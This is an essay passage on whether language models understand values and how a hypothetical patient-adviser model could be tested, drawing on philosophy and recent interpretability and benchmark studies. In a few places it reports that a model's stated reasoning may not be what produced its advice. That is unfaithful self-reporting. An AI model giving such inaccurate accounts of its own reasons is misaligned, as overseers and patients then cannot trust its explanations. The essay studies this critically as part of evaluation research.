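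On Dennett's view, anything that finds its way among values well enough understands them, and understanding comes in degrees. The bedside alarm has almost no competence beyond ringing, so he could say that it understands almost nothing about pain. The taxi model is harder for his view, because its behaviour persuaded careful examiners that it had no map when it had a good one. A follower of Dennett can reply that they hadn't yet examined enough behaviour. That may be so, but the evidence that settled whether it had a map came from inside the model.

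Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, therefore define understanding partly by a model's internal workings. They distinguish three kinds. A model has conceptual understanding when it links the many ways in which one thing can appear. It understands the state of the world when it connects such concepts with facts and updates as the facts change. It has principled understanding when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact mechanism that connects them. Claude's vector for fear, which responds to a dangerous dose even when no words express fear, looks like an example of conceptual understanding. An adviser would need to understand the state of the world to register that the patient has finished her book. It would have principled understanding if one mechanism connected pain, lost sleep and neglected friends, while a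 weaker adviser would have a separate association for each.

### Hills's six abilities

Alison Hills's account can be checked more directly than Searle's or Dennett's because it breaks understanding down into abilities. She distinguishes understanding from knowledge. A new nurse told by a colleague not to wake a patient may know that waking her would be wrong, but be unable to say why or to judge what to do about the patient in the next bed. On Hills's account, someone who understands why an act is wrong has six abilities, which also apply fairly naturally to understanding what is good or bad for a patient.

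| Ability | What the adviser would do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Hear that treatment would leave too little time for the book, and see why this counts against it | Mixed, to judge by Basu's pilot |
| Explain in one's own words | Help her son see why she might refuse | Strong, at least in fluency |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Infer from "she needs eight years and would have six" that treatment has a serious cost | Good in ordinary cases, since GPT-5.4 usually identified the life that most people prefer |
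| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | Work out what a man who wants to see his daughter qualify would lose | Uncertain, and most uncertain for unusual patients |
| Give the right reason for a conclusion | Name the book, and not the hospital's parking, as the reason to refuse | Hard to judge, because a model can name a reason that played no part in its advice |
| Give a similar reason for a similar conclusion | On learning that the treatment would be wrong for a pianist, suspect that it affects the hands | Hard to judge for the same reason |

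An adviser could have all six abilities even if everything it knows came from other people's writing. Hills's complaint about testimony is about people who accept a verdict and can't do anything further with it, so it doesn't apply to a machine that can use the reasons. The list also doesn't include caring, so an amoralist could have all six.

The obvious objection is that Block's machine would seem to have these abilities too, for an hour. Hills has since described this sort of understanding as a kind of intellectual know-how, which suggests a reply. Someone who knows how to swim can cope with an unfamiliar current, while Block's machine can only replay what its makers foresaw. But a tester who sees only the answers has to infer whether an ability produced them, and that inference has proved difficult.

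### Explaining a concept and failing to use it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams designed for people don't support this inference when a machine takes them. People tend to misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and write haikus with the same fault. So an examiner can learn a lot from a few well-chosen questions. If machines misunderstand in ways that people don't, they may answer those questions correctly and fail elsewhere. The team calls this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great.

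"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as "slant rhyme" and "sunk cost fallacy". The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they misclassified about 27.5% of examples and failed in 40% of their attempts to produce or edit one. (The paper gives the classification error rate as 0.55 because it doubles the figure so that guessing would score 1.) In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it and then acknowledged that they didn't rhyme.

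*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the team didn't measure how people would do on the same tasks. It also argues that doubling the rates makes them look worse, but it mistakenly halves the rates for producing and editing examples, which the team hadn't doubled. The missing comparison with people is the most serious problem. Plenty of readers can define a Shakespearean sonnet and hear that their own attempt doesn't scan, yet still can't write a better one. GPT-4o's bad rhymes may likewise be a failure of execution.

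Another experiment is less open to this objection. Models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. Someone with a mistaken but consistent idea of slant rhyme would still label her own examples as she had intended them. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, did so less than 2% of the time. This inconsistency is therefore not a fixed feature of language models, and all the models in the study are now old.

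The gap between explaining and applying hasn't disappeared. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tests for it in *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people know and want. A model might correctly say that a nurse hasn't noticed an empty drip, then predict that she will change it. The gap was large on one set of questions and ranged from almost nothing to 8.5 percentage points on another. On a third, one model did better at applying than at explaining. Prompts that helped the models reason recovered some of the lost accuracy, as did additional training. When a prompt alone recovers accuracy, the model probably had the relevant knowledge and hadn't used it, like the taxi model with its map.

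### Right answers for the right reasons

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini, Joshua May and others propose a programme of tests for moral competence as opposed to mere performance. They think competence matters for predicting how a model will behave and for deciding how far the public should trust it. Getting a thousand familiar cases right wouldn't reassure a hospital that wanted to use the model to allocate organs, since the next case may be unfamiliar.

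The roadmap identifies several obstacles: a model may reproduce moral reasoning it has read, moral decisions depend on many considerations whose relevance changes with the context, and people in different cultures disagree about the right answers. Haas and colleagues recommend combining *adversarial* tests, designed to expose imitation, with *confirmatory* ones, designed to find positive signs of competence. An adversarial test for the patient's adviser could use a man who wants to stop physiotherapy for a sprained ankle but writes about it in the language of the dying, with talk of dignity and having fought long enough. If the adviser responded with sympathy about his last months, it would be reacting to his wording rather than his situation.

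The roadmap is a plan and has no results to assess, but *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reports a study close to what it proposes. On the short moral stories that researchers usually use, language models generally did better than people without training in ethics. When the relevant facts were buried among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than those people. The second test is closer to the adviser's work, because a patient describing her situation will also mention irrelevant things, such as parking and the weather.

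*MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) evaluates how a model reasons about a dilemma as well as the conclusion it reaches. But a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer, as Sofroniew and colleagues found when they steered Claude with the vector for "desperate". According to MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, existing benchmarks also define moral competence differently, and so lead to different conclusions about the same abilities. A hospital told that a model had passed would need to ask what the examiners counted as passing.

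### Tests for value

The research on streets, concepts and moral reasoning suggests six tests for the patient's adviser. The tests must use cases that people who understand the matter can agree on, which rules out invented habits such as listening to unicorns.

| Test | What passing would show | What failing would show |
|---|---|---|
| Change one fact that matters and one that doesn't | In these cases, the advice depends on the reason | The adviser follows a learned route, or it has missed the fact. Pointing the fact out helps to show which |
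| Describe the same patient twice, in different words and a different order, and ask the same follow-up questions | The adviser recognises one life under two descriptions | The wording affects the advice, as the order of the stories affected GPT-5.4's choices |
| Describe two patients who need the same advice now for different reasons, then change their circumstances | It keeps track of the reasons as well as the next step | It has merged two lives, as the Othello models merged positions with the same legal moves |
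| Ask it to explain a value, invent a case of it and later judge that case | Its explanations and judgements fit together | It has conflicting ideas of the value, or can describe it but not produce it |
| Give it a reason why one of its judgements was wrong | It revises the judgements that depend on that reason and leaves the others alone | It has accepted a new answer without seeing what the reason supports |
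| Find the internal representation of a reason and alter it | The reason helps to produce the advice | The stated reason may be decoration, or the researchers may have found the wrong pattern |

Block's machine could pass the first five tests within its hour, because its makers could have foreseen every question. It would fail the last because it doesn't represent reasons, so researchers would have nothing to alter. The last test is therefore the most informative, but it is also the hardest to carry out. Beckmann and colleagues could check their results against a street map, but nobody has a complete list of the reasons that bear on a patient's choice. Researchers could start with a single reason, such as the time she needs for her book, and see whether weakening its representation changed the advice about treatment but not about parking.

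Searle could accept a perfect test result and still deny that the adviser understood anything. He would have to say the same about any program, whatever its behavior or representations, so a hospital could use the tests, but not his objection, to choose between advisers.

Doctors should take the first five tests too. Some would change their advice if they heard the same facts in a different order, and some would forget to ask the perfumer what she did for a living. We would think they had been careless or had misjudged a patient, and would want to know how often this happened before concluding that they didn't understand what they were advising about.
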